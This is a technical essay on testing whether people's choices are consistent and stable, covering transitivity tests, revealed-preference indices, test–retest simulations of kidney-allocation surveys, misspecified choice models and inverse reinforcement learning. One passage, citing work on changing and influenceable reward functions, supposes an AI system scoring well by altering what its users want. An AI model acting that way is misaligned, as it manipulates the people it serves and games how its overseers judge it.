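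| Options | Pairs | Coin-tosser passes | Fixed ranking with 10% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 55% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% | 37% |

Almost everyone passes a test of transitivity when there are few options, but when there are many, a few mistakes make people fail even if they have a consistent ranking. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that, with three options, several random ways of choosing rarely produce cycles, so a small number of cycles does not prove that people have fixed preferences and make occasional mistakes.

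Asking every pair twice helps distinguish cycles caused by errors from cycles in a person's true preferences. Suppose a participant changes 18 percent of their answers. If their preferences are fixed, this implies an error rate of 10 percent, because two answers differ when exactly one is an error (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). At this error rate, a person who has a true ranking of three options would show a cycle in 9 percent of rounds, but would show the same cycle in both rounds less than 1 percent of the time. Someone whose true preferences form a cycle would show it in both rounds 53 percent of the time.

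#### When the ranking itself changes

The calculation with errors assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example where preferences change. A university teacher always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she has a clear ranking each day.

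They therefore test a weaker condition. If the person always chooses according to some ranking, but perhaps a different one each time, the choice probabilities for any three options must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For the teacher, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. Another teacher, who picks A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time but A over C only 70 percent, fails with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though her majority choices are transitive. With up to five options, these inequalities capture everything the changing-rankings model implies.

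Regenwetter and colleagues used this test to reexamine a famous 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices between gambles. Tversky had picked eight students from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to such choices. Only one of the eight significantly violated the inequalities. In the researchers' own experiment, with 18 participants and three sets of gambles, only two of the 54 data sets did, which is about what chance would produce. They estimated that their test would detect 77 percent of violations, on average, with 20 answers per pair. They did not apply it to a second experiment by Tversky because that experiment had only three answers per pair, which were too few. *Risky decision making* notes that several other attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern also failed.

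Passing this test is weak evidence of stability. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has probabilities of one half throughout, so the left side of the inequality is 0.5 and they pass comfortably. One real data set fitted the model perfectly even though it contained 49 cycles in 20 rounds of choices, almost the same as the average of 50 expected from coin-tossing. Because the model allows a person's ranking to change with every answer, fitting it doesn't show that the ranking lasts. A researcher needs evidence of that to report the person's weights.

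In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) questions the assumption that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. In earlier studies of the same kind of data, Birnbaum and co-workers had instead assumed that each participant had fixed preferences and made errors, at a rate that could differ between pairs. Those studies also found transitive preferences, with error rates from a few percent to more than 20 percent. The two approaches lead to the same conclusion about transitivity but explain differently why answers vary, and for a study of stable preferences the reason answers vary matters more than transitivity.

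### Budgets and Afriat's index

Economists have a similar test for people who divide a budget between several goods. If someone buys one bundle when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions between such choices, including indirect ones through a chain of other bundles. According to a theorem by Sydney Afriat, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

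For example, suppose a shopper has $10 on each of two days:

| | Price of apples | Price of bread | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's bundle and had $2 left. If the shopper prefers more to less, no utility function can explain both purchases.

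Afriat's index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious the contradictions are. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines it by shrinking the budgets, so that a purchase counts as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which the choices satisfy GARP. In the example it is 0.80, so the shopper's choices are consistent if we ignore differences of up to 20 percent of the budget. An index of 1 normally means there are no contradictions.

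### How often random choices would pass

Passing a consistency test means little if almost any behaviour would pass. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking this by simulating people who choose at random from each budget and measuring the share who fail, which is called Bronars' power. For the transitivity test, it is 25 percent with three options and 88 percent with five.

Power can be very high when there are few goods and the budgets overlap well. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which compared a language model's choices with people's, reports that 99.9 percent of random choosers failed on its budgets. But power falls quickly as the number of goods grows. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) simulated random choosers facing prices that varied about as much as real grocery prices. With ten purchases,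 more than 90 percent passed once there were nine goods, and with 50 purchases, 95 percent passed once there were 20.

A contradiction requires the shopper to spend an unusually large amount on particular goods at the wrong prices. Random spending over many goods tends to be spread fairly evenly, so contradictions are rare. Crawford and Tian restored much of the test's power by assuming that people make separate decisions about groups of goods. With 24 goods and ten purchases, almost every random chooser passed the ordinary test, but at most 7 percent passed when the goods were divided into six groups of four. The stricter test also rejects people who have a consistent utility function but don't separate the goods in that way.

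Allowing for a few mistakes also reduces a test's power to detect random choice. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choosers would pass one of the consistency tests 9 percent of the time with no errors allowed and 40 percent of the time with two allowed.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed an index that takes power into account:

Selten's index = share of people who pass − share of random choosers who pass

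If 90 percent of participants pass a transitivity test, the index is 0.78 with five options but only 0.15 with three. Researchers can apply the same idea to one person by taking that person's Afriat index and subtracting the average index of random choosers who face the same budgets. In the study of GPT, this difference averaged 0.28 for the model's choices about risk and 0.26 for people's. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) makes the same adjustment for supermarket shoppers because they face different prices, so their scores would otherwise not be comparable.

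But random choice is an easy benchmark to beat. Someone who always buys the same good, or always picks the younger patient, passes every test without weighing anything. A harder benchmark draws simulated choices from those of real participants, which the study of GPT also did as a check. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) develops tests that treat each observed choice as random and also work for pairwise comparisons. Even a powerful test shows only that some utility function fits the answers, not that a weighted sum does.

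### Several preferences or one with errors

When no single ranking fits, the person may have one ranking and make mistakes, or several rankings that apply in different situations. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) illustrates the difference with diners who choose from ten dishes. If a restaurant also offers frog legs, they infer that the chef is good and choose dishes that are hard to cook; otherwise they choose easy ones. They also make occasional errors.

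An analyst who knows nothing about the frog legs can look for the rankings that explain the most choices:

| Number of rankings | Share of choices explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 6 | almost 100% |

A method by Houtman and Maks allows one ranking and counts everything else as error, which would make the diners look irrational more than half the time. A method by Kalai and colleagues allows as many rankings as it takes to explain every choice, which would turn the diners' slips into four extra preferences. Liang's method adds a ranking only if it explains at least some minimum number of additional choices. It chooses the number of rankings k that minimises

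k + λ × number of unexplained choices

A ranking must explain at least 1/λ choices that the other rankings do not. The method works because real preferences produce many exceptions that are consistent with each other, while errors produce scattered ones.

Liang proves that a suitable λ recovers the true number of rankings if there are enough choices, the rankings often lead to different choices, and errors are rare. The error rate can't exceed about 10 percent with five rankings, or 5 percent with ten.

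This method can't count preferences from surveys that show only two options at a time. Any ranking and its exact reverse together explain every possible answer, because whichever option a person picks from a pair, one of the two rankings puts it first. The researcher would need to offer at least three options in some questions, or record something about the circumstances of each choice, such as the session in which it took place. Liang shows that information about context can make it possible to recover the rankings themselves. For example, the analyst of the restaurant data could recover them if they knew which menus included frog legs.

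## Separating a change in the person from error in the fit

A participant takes the kidney survey on Monday and again on Thursday, and the fitted weight on dependents rises from 0.5 to 1.2. With 60 choices per session, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.33. If the person's weights had not changed, the two estimates would typically differ by 0.47 (0.33 × √2), and about one time in 20 they would differ by more than 0.92. Estimation error could therefore easily produce the observed difference of 0.7. Even a difference above 0.92 would be weak evidence of a change if the researcher had looked at all eight weights, because with no real change there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one weight differing by that much.

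To conclude that the person changed, the researcher has to show that the sessions differ by more than they would for someone with fixed preferences. The researcher can estimate that expected difference by simulating sessions in which preferences stay fixed.

### A simulated respondent who never changes

Boerstler and colleagues ran two small studies in which they asked participants to complete up to ten sessions of a kidney survey over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and the survey used five features. In the second study, people were nearly 99 percent consistent on repeated easy pairs and about 86 to 88 percent consistent on repeated contested ones. Participants changed their answers more often when the two patients were close and when they took longer to decide. Someone with fixed weights would do the same, because a choice between nearly equal utilities is close to a coin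 toss and usually takes longer.

The researchers also fitted a logistic model to each session and measured model agreement, the share of possible pairs on which two sessions' models predict the same choice. As a control, they simulated a respondent that always followed the same rule and fitted session models to its answers in the same way.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreement, simulated rule-follower | 90.3% | 89.3% |
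| Model agreement, real people | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Disagreement in the simulation as a share of disagreement in real people | 64% | 62% |

Well over half of the disagreement on 15 to 17 percent of pairs appears even when nothing changes. Without the control, a reader would probably take all of it as a sign that people's values had shifted. The rule-follower's models differ because each session includes a limited number of questions, which leave a range of weights possible. If the answers in one session show only that a dependent is worth between three and eight life years, and those in another show only that a dependent is worth between two and five, the software may estimate six the first time and three the second.

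#### Adding noise to the control

Noise in the person's answers could explain some or all of the remaining gap of about six percentage points. Real people's answers vary around what their utilities predict, while the rule-follower never makes a mistake. A stricter control would have fixed weights and the same amount of noise as the real person. Its session models would agree less often than the rule-follower's, leaving less disagreement to attribute to change.

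In the earlier eight-weight example, a rough calculation suggests that models fitted to two sessions of 60 choices would agree on only about 80 percent of pairs, even if the person had not changed. The calculation assumes that the feature differences are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Two weighted sums then disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between their lists of weights divided by 180 degrees. Errors in a fit to 60 choices turn the weights about 25 degrees away from their true direction, and two such fits are typically about 35 degrees apart, so they disagree on 35/180 of pairs, or about 20 percent. With 240 choices per session, agreement would rise to about 90 percent.

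The 80 percent is not a benchmark for the study by Boerstler and colleagues, because the example has more weights and its simulated person is noisier than their participants seem to have been. But noise would explain the whole gap if it lowered the rule-follower's agreement by only about six points.

Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) used a noisy control of this kind in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*. In one experiment, 69 people played the same learning game twice, five weeks apart, choosing repeatedly between pictures that won or lost money with different probabilities. The model had a consistency parameter, which was higher for less random choices, and two learning rates, which measured how strongly a gain or a loss changed the person's expectations. The researchers then simulated 100 people with fixed parameters playing the game twice. The table gives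 the correlation between the two occasions.

| Parameter | Simulated, fitted separately | Real, fitted separately | Simulated, hierarchical | Real, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Learning rate, gains | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Learning rate, losses | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

Simulated people with perfectly stable preferences reached correlations of only 0.44 to 0.74 when the researchers fitted each person separately, so a correlation of 0.5 in real data could have occurred without any change in preferences. The correlations for real people were far lower, and the kind of noise simulated does not explain the gap.

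The gap could still have causes other than change in the people. The simulated people learned exactly as the model assumes, and real people may not. Schaaf and colleagues also drew the simulated parameters from the distribution of estimates in the first session. Estimation error makes those estimates more spread out than the true parameters, and more varied people are easier to tell apart, so the simulated correlations are probably somewhat too high.

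*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* reports that the least stable parameters were those recovered poorly in simulations, which points to estimation error. It adds that differences between visits could reflect a real change in the person's state, such as greater fatigue on the second visit.

#### When real people fall short of the control

Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result with the same kind of control in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*. They followed 90 people who did seven online tasks every week for 12 weeks, including choices between lotteries and between sooner and later payments. They then simulated 90 people whose parameters stayed at their first-week values. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone's estimates stay the same. The simulated people scored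 close to 1 on every parameter, while the real people's scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.99. Assuming the models were right, there were therefore enough trials to show that something about the people varied.

Part of the variation had a direction. With practice, people's choices became less random in both of these tasks. They also took more risks and became more willing to wait for a larger payment. The researchers modelled practice as a change that is fast at first and then levels off:

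parameter in week t = baseline + d × (1 − t^(−b)) + effects of mood + noise

Here d is the largest change that practice can cause and b is how quickly that change happens. Practice effects remained without the first week's data, so early misunderstanding of the tasks does not fully explain them. However, for most parameters, a large part of the variation fitted neither practice nor mood, and the model treated it as noise.

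Risk attitude in the lottery task was still very stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95. A parameter can drift measurably while people keep almost the same relative positions, because most of them drift in the same direction.

### The larger kidney study

Keswani and colleagues studied change in moral preferences with many more people, analysing the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. Sessions took about 22 minutes on average, and consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart. People who did all five took a little over eight days.

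Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the side of each patient randomised. Two pairs had seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other, two had two features favouring each patient and four ties, and two had four features favouring each patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and less often on the pairs with the fewest trade-offs.

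To measure change in the weights, the researchers fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. They corrected the agreement for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models would agree half the time by chance, an observed agreement of 80 percent becomes 0.60 after correction. Corrected agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

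They then divided participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | What the fitted models showed across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, starting from a wider mix of features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout |
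| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most features, with large changes in their importance |

These differences also affected how well software could predict people's choices. The researchers trained a separate neural network for each person on 80 percent of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. GPT-2, a language model trained on half of everyone's answers together, had a gap of only five points, but it predicted worse than the individual networks in all four groups.

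### Which of these results need a real change

Keswani and colleagues argue that unstable answers are more than random noise because they are associated with how difficult the pair was, how many features the person used and how long they took. These associations are weak evidence. In a logit model with fixed weights, answers change most often on close pairs, so difficulty should predict instability. Noise can also make people appear to use more features, because noisier answers lead to larger errors in the fitted weights, and features that a person ignores then receive some weight.

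The study has no simulated stable respondent, but it is possible to work out roughly what one would do:

| Result | What noisy people with fixed weights would show |
|---|---|
| People with unstable answers also have unstable models (correlation 0.65) | A positive correlation, if some people are noisier than others |
| In the least stable group, the total change in feature importance grows with each session (correlation 0.74) | Growth, because the measure is a running total that cannot fall |
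| Predictions are worse in the least stable group | Worse predictions, because noisy answers are harder to learn from and to predict |
| Model agreement falls as the gap between sessions grows | No trend |
| Error rises with the number of questions since training, most clearly in the least stable group | No trend |
| People with stable answers rely on fewer features in later sessions | No trend |

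Dividing any sample at two medians produces up to four groups, so the four groups here are not evidence of four kinds of preference change. If people differed only in noise, most would fall in the two groups where both measures are high or both are low, and three-quarters of the participants did.

The trends are better evidence of a change in the person. Each session had the same number of questions, so sampling error should be about the same size in the first session as in the fifth. If a person's weights and noise were fixed, the sampling error also would not depend on the time between sessions.

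#### Whether fatigue could produce the trends

The noise in a person's choices can change during a study. People may get bored and answer carelessly, or get used to the task and answer more consistently. *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, a study of risky choice, found that noise faded with repetition for some people and persisted for others.

Fatigue that adds the same amount of noise each session would not by itself make model agreement fall as the gap between sessions grows. Comparing sessions 1 and 5 pairs the least noisy session with the noisiest, so the average noise is the same as for comparisons between neighbouring sessions. But a single unusual session could produce the trend. If people were still working out how to answer in session 1, the model fitted to that session would agree poorly with all the others. Session 1 is part of every comparison four sessions apart, but only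 one in four comparisons between neighbouring sessions. Especially careless answers in session 5 would have the same effect.

Differences between people could also produce the correlation of −0.12, which combines all pairs of sessions from all participants. If participants who took longer to return were also less careful, longer gaps would go with lower agreement even if nobody changed. Comparing each person's longer gaps only with their own shorter ones would avoid this problem. The correlation is also small, since the time between sessions accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the ranks of the agreement scores.

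Fatigue is a more serious problem for the trend in prediction error. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tracked its errors in later ones. For the least stable group, the errors rose significantly after training on session 1, 3 or 4. A model trained on session 4 can only be tested on session 5, so that rise occurred within a single session of about 22 minutes. It was about as large as the rise over the four sessions after session 1, according to the regression results in the appendix. Tiredness is a more plausible explanation for a rise within one sitting than a change in moral values over several days.

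The shift towards fewer features is ambiguous in a different way. Keswani and colleagues suggest that tired participants may have concentrated on what mattered most to them to save effort, or that people may have settled on a simpler view as they gained experience. The shift could also come from a drop in noise alone, because a model fitted to less noisy choices gives weight to fewer features by accident.

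The study shows that people's answers were more predictable at some times than at others, which noise of a constant size can't explain. It doesn't establish how much of this came from a change in what people valued. Because six pairs appeared twice in each session, a researcher could learn more by checking whether agreement within sessions was unusually low at the start or end of the study. The published stability score doesn't show this, because it combines repeats within and between sessions.

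### Testing for change in a new study

A researcher can compare each participant with a simulated version of the same person who does not change.

1. **Fit one set of weights to all the person's sessions.** This assumes no change and gives more precise weights than a single session. With few sessions, the researcher can use Firth's penalty or partial pooling.
2. **Simulate the person's answers.** The simulated person sees exactly the same questions in the same sessions and answers according to the fitted probabilities, including noise.
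3. **Fit each simulated session.** The researcher uses the same software and settings as for the real sessions and calculates the model agreement between every two sessions.
4. **Repeat the simulation about 1,000 times.** The results show how far sessions differ through sampling error alone.
5. **Compare the real person with this range.** If their average agreement is below that of 95 percent of the simulations, constant weights and noise are a poor explanation.
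6. **Test for a trend over time.** Gradual change should make sessions that are further apart less similar.

In the first step, the simulated person must be as noisy as the real one. Maximum-likelihood weights from a single session are usually too large, so a simulated person based on them would be too consistent, and real people would appear to have changed when they had not. If the person did change, fitting all sessions together treats the change as noise, which makes the simulated person too noisy and can hide the change. Repeating pairs within a session provides a check, since the simulated person should give the same answer to a repeated pair about as often as the real person does.

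With 404 participants, about 20 would fall below the 95 percent limit by chance even if nobody changed. The researcher should therefore check whether clearly more than 20 do, and shouldn't describe each person below the limit as someone whose values changed.

#### Trends in repeated answers

Researchers can also look for a trend without fitting any weights. Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, counts how many answers differ between each pair of rounds of the same questions, then calculates whether the count rises with the number of rounds between them. If nothing changes over time, the order of the answers shouldn't matter, so the test randomly reorders each question's answers across rounds and repeats the calculation many times to estimate what chance would produce.

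Birnbaum applied this to the 20 rounds of one set of gambles in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 participants, answers differed more between rounds that were further apart. The correlation was significant for six participants, when about one would be expected by chance. One person's first three or four rounds closely resembled each other and differed from most of the later ones. Critics argue that the test's false-alarm rate is unknown and that the data pass an older test of the same assumptions.

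Reordering whole sessions works for fitted weights too, but a single person rarely completes enough sessions. Five evenly spaced sessions can be arranged in 120 orders, but each order gives the same gaps as its reverse, so there are only 60 different results. Three sessions give only three different results, so even the most extreme one has a one-in-three probability. The researcher should instead reorder the sessions within each person and average the trend over everyone. This also removes the effect of differences between people who return quickly and people who return late.

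#### Distinguishing new weights from new noise

If the tests show a change, the researcher still has to determine whether the weights or the noise changed. The test that Swait and Louviere proposed for comparing groups also works for two sessions from one person. It checks whether separate weights for each session fit much better than one shared set of weights with a different amount of noise in each session. With only 60 answers per session, the usual threshold is unreliable, so the researcher should set it from simulations in which only the noise changes.

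Another way to isolate noise is to retest people before their preferences have had time to change. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* repeats its measurement of life values within minutes, and these values usually take years to change.

For one person, these tests detect only large changes. With two sessions of 60 choices, a weight would have to change by about 1.3 to be detected 80 percent of the time, which is nearly twice the true weight of 0.75 in the example. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the person's preferences are stable. Changes shared by a whole group are much easier to detect. If 404 people all changed by the same amount, a change of about 0.07 would be enough.

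### Earlier preferences or later ones

If the tests show that a participant's preferences really did change, Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preferences, the later ones, an average or none of them. They argue that the answer depends on why the person changed. If someone thought harder about kidney allocation and decided that past crimes should not count, the later weights represent that person better. If the person ignored past crimes in the last session because they were tired and wanted to finish, the earlier weights represent them better.

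The same fitted weights can have different causes, which call for different responses. People who rely on fewer features over time may have reached a settled view, which would favour their later answers, or they may have stopped reading the full descriptions. People who keep using many features and contradict themselves may still be undecided, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases and waiting. If they instead prefer to judge each case as a whole, the researchers suggest using their current preferences and pointing out the contradictions.

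Existing methods assume in advance why a person's choices are inconsistent. Some give recent choices more weight, which suits people who are learning what they think, while others treat inconsistent choices as errors, which suits people whose attention wanders. Choices alone rarely show which kind of person a participant is, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. A researcher could show a participant a pair they answered differently in two sessions and ask which answer they stand by.

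Self-reports also need checking. At the end of the last session, participants in the kidney study rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted models for people with stable answers, apparently because they reported using more features than they did. They may have been describing the decision they thought they ought to make, which could be a reason to give the ratings some weight.

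Relying on people's latest preferences is particularly risky when the software can influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that people's preferences may change as they interact with AI systems, so methods that assume fixed preferences may be unsound. If developers always judged a system by what its users want afterwards, it could score well by changing what they want.

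Averaging several sessions can be more accurate than using only the latest one, even when the goal is to estimate the later preferences. Suppose a weight rises by 0.1 per session over five sessions. The average of all five estimates is 0.2 too low for the current weight, but its standard error is only 0.15, so its typical total error is 0.25. The estimate from the last session alone avoids this bias, but its standard error is 0.33. In this example, using only the last session becomes more accurate when the weight changes by more than about 0.15 per session.

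## Working out what the weights mean when the model is wrong

If the choice model is wrong, two surveys that ask different questions can produce different weights for a person whose preferences never change. The software gives no warning, because a wrong model is as easy to fit as a right one. The estimates still converge and the standard errors still shrink as answers accumulate.

### Where a wrong model settles

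White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum-likelihood estimates from a wrong model still converge to a well-defined limit. For a choice model, the limit is the set of best-fitting weights, whose predictions diverge least from the true choice probabilities. Suppose a person picks A with probability p and the model predicts q. The divergence for that question is

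p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The best-fitting weights minimise its average over the questions in the survey, so a type of question that makes up half the survey has half the influence.

For example, suppose a participant has a weight of 0.20 per life year up to ten years and zero for each year beyond that. Half the questions offer ten years against five, and the participant picks the longer gain 73 percent of the time. The other half offer 20 years against 15, and the participant picks at random. The gap is five years in every question, so a model with a single weight per life year must predict the same percentage for all of them. The best fit is the average, 62 percent, which implies a weight of 0.094. If three-quarters of the questions offered 20 years against 15, the fitted weight would be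 0.046.

With 10,000 answers to the first survey, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.086 to 0.102. It would exclude both of the values this participant places on a year, which are 0.20 below ten years and zero above. More answers would narrow the interval around a number that depends on the mix of questions as much as on the person.

White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong, and gave more general versions that remain valid. Statistical packages offer standard errors based on this work, usually called "robust" or "sandwich" standard errors. These standard errors correct the width of the confidence interval, but the interval is still centred on the best-fitting weight.

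### The same person with two different slopes

How the fitted weight depends on the questions is easiest to see without noise. Suppose a researcher could observe utility directly, and a participant's utility rises by one unit per life year up to ten years and then stays flat. The researcher fits a straight line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the observed utilities.

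If the survey covers gains from 0 to 10 years, the slope is exactly 1. If it covers gains spread evenly from 0 to 25 years, the slope is the covariance of life years and utility divided by the variance of life years, 18.3 / 52.1, or 0.35. The weight falls by about two-thirds even though the person's preferences are the same.

Exchange rates are safe to compare when two groups differ only in noise, but not here. If one dependent adds four units of utility, a dependent is worth four life years in the first survey and 11 in the second.

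*Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses this dependence to define misspecification. A model is misspecified if the quantity it estimates changes with the values of the features in the data. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that two studies with seemingly contradictory results may both be correct, because they covered different ranges of a curved relationship. It adds that a model is more likely to look right over a narrow range. In the survey of 0 to 10 years, the straight line fits perfectly, so those data could not reveal the threshold. The researcher would discover it only by asking about longer gains, or by using the model to predict them and getting 25 units of utility for 25 years when the true value is 10.

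This is also why adaptive questioning can go wrong when the model is wrong, since it changes the mix of questions in response to the answers.

### Common errors and the bias each one causes

Leaving out an interaction has much the same effect as leaving out a threshold. Suppose dependents have a weight of 0.8 when both patients stand to gain many years and no weight otherwise. If a model without this interaction is fitted to pairs that differ only by one dependent, the fitted weight is 0.38 when both patients have long gains in half the pairs and 0.15 when they do in a fifth, and neither weight is correct for any pair.

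Some people follow a lexicographic rule, which ranks the features and uses the second only to break ties on the first. For example, a participant might always favour the patient with more dependents and look at life years only if the numbers of dependents are equal. No weighted sum captures this rule in general, but one can imitate it within any single survey by making the weight on dependents large enough. If the biggest gap in the survey is 15 life years, the answers imply that a dependent is worth more than 15 life years, and if the researcher widens that gap to 30, they imply more than 30. The implied exchange rate depends on the biggest gap the researcher chose and does not describe this participant, who would not trade a dependent for any number of years.

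Noise that varies with difficulty also distorts exchange rates. If questions about dependents are harder and double the noise, the participant with weights of 0.10 per life year and 0.40 per dependent will have a fitted weight of 0.10 in pairs that differ only in life years, but 0.20 in pairs that differ only in dependents. A dependent then seems to be worth two life years instead of four. Questions that trade one feature against the other partly protect against this. Between one more dependent and four more life years, the participant still chooses each option half the time, however noisy the choice is, as long as the noise is symmetric.

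The effect of omitting a feature depends on whether it is correlated with the others. Suppose participants give each year of a patient's age a weight of −0.02, and patients are on average two years younger for each extra life year they would gain. A model without age adds the effect of age to the weight on life years, which rises from 0.10 to 0.14. If age is unrelated to the other features, omitting it acts like extra noise, which shrinks all the other weights but barely changes their ratios. The weights shrink by roughly 30 percent if age contributes as much variance to the utility gap as the noise does.

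A mixed population can look like a single noisy person. Suppose the patients in each pair differ by one unit on each of two features, life years and dependents. Half the respondents have a weight of 2 on life years and 0 on dependents, and the other half have the reverse. When one patient is ahead on both features, 88 percent of respondents pick that patient. When the features conflict, the two halves tend to favor different patients, and the choices split evenly overall. One person with a weight of 1 on each feature would produce the same percentages, so the researcher might describe a compromise that nobody holds. As in the earlier example of a 60–40 split, repeated questions would expose the mistake. The same confusion arises with one person who follows different values on different days.

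### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

The noise can undermine a model even if its utility function is right. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give an example with two options. The gamble pays $60 with a 10 percent chance and $1 otherwise, and the safe option pays $5. The utility of an amount x is

u(x) = x^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω)

where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. Without noise, people with ω below about 0.19 take the gamble and everyone else takes the $5. A model of noisy choice should therefore predict less gambling as ω rises. The table compares three ways of adding logistic noise, each with a scale of 1 in its own units. The percentages follow from the formulas.

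| ω | Noise added to utility | Noise added to ω | Noise added to the gamble's equivalent in sure money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 42% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% | 4% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% | 2% |

The first column shows the standard logit model. Its predicted rate of gambling falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises, because a high ω compresses the utility scale. When ω is 2, the utilities of $5 and $60 differ by only 0.18, which is small compared with the noise, so the predicted rate moves towards 50 percent. A person who gambles 33 percent of the time could have an ω of 0.32 or 2.

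Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier, under the two most common families of utility functions and any noise of this kind. Larger payoffs make it worse, because the turning point moves down towards the ω at which the two options are equally good. The model also cannot estimate risk aversion above a certain limit, even for people who are extremely risk-averse.

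They recommend adding the noise to ω instead, as in the second column, which always gives the expected direction. In data from 253 people, the average estimate of ω was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under the alternative. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The theory predicts this wider gap, although nobody knows these people's true ω. The same problem exists in theory for choices between earlier and later payments, but it hardly mattered in these data, where the estimates were 0.27 and 0.26.

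A model that adds noise to ω gives an option zero probability if another option is better at every value of ω. A single careless click on the worse option then rules out every possible ω, so a researcher who uses this model needs to allow for slips separately.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism but argue that it goes too far, because it is not always clear that more risk aversion should mean less gambling. They show that some models already in use meet a weaker version of the requirement, including one that converts gambles into equivalent sums of money. Such a conversion helps in this example because the gamble's equivalent keeps falling as ω rises, from $1.93 at 0.75 to $1.11 at 2 (third column), while the $5 stays at $5.

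### Wrong models of behaviour in AI

Developers face the same question in inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI system infers a reward function from human behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which mistakes about human behaviour still leave a usable reward function, assuming unlimited data. To count as usable, the learned reward must have the same best courses of action as the true one or, under a stricter standard, rank all courses of action in the same order.

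| Assumption about the person | Same best courses of action if | Same ranking of all courses of action if |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | The assumption is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Acts noisily, by the logistic rule | The person takes the best action most often in every situation | Only the amount of noise is wrong |

The second row is fairly reassuring if the system will only be used to choose the best action. Suppose it learns from a nurse who makes the right choice 90 percent of the time by day but, when tired, only 60 percent of the time at night. The system learns the right action for both situations. But because the nurse avoids daytime errors more reliably, it infers that they are about five times as serious as night-time errors, when night-time errors are actually more serious. A developer who used the learned reward to choose between a system that errs only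 by day and one that errs only at night would wrongly choose the one that errs at night.

The result also requires that the assumed model can reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. With a separate reward for every situation and action, the logistic rule can reproduce any behaviour in which every action sometimes occurs. A weighted sum of a few features usually can't. For example, it can't reproduce the choices of the participant who stops caring after ten life years. The result therefore covers mistakes about the noise but not about the utility formula.

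Mistakes about how much a person discounts later rewards do more harm. Suppose a person takes a reward of 5 now over a reward of 10 seven steps later, because they discount by 10 percent per step. Fitting a model that assumes 1 percent would put the later reward's value below 5.4 instead of at 10. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, none of the standard models is guaranteed to identify the best actions if it assumes the wrong discount rate or is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. In 2022 they expected small mistakes of this kind to do little harm, but in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) they found that even mild ones can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

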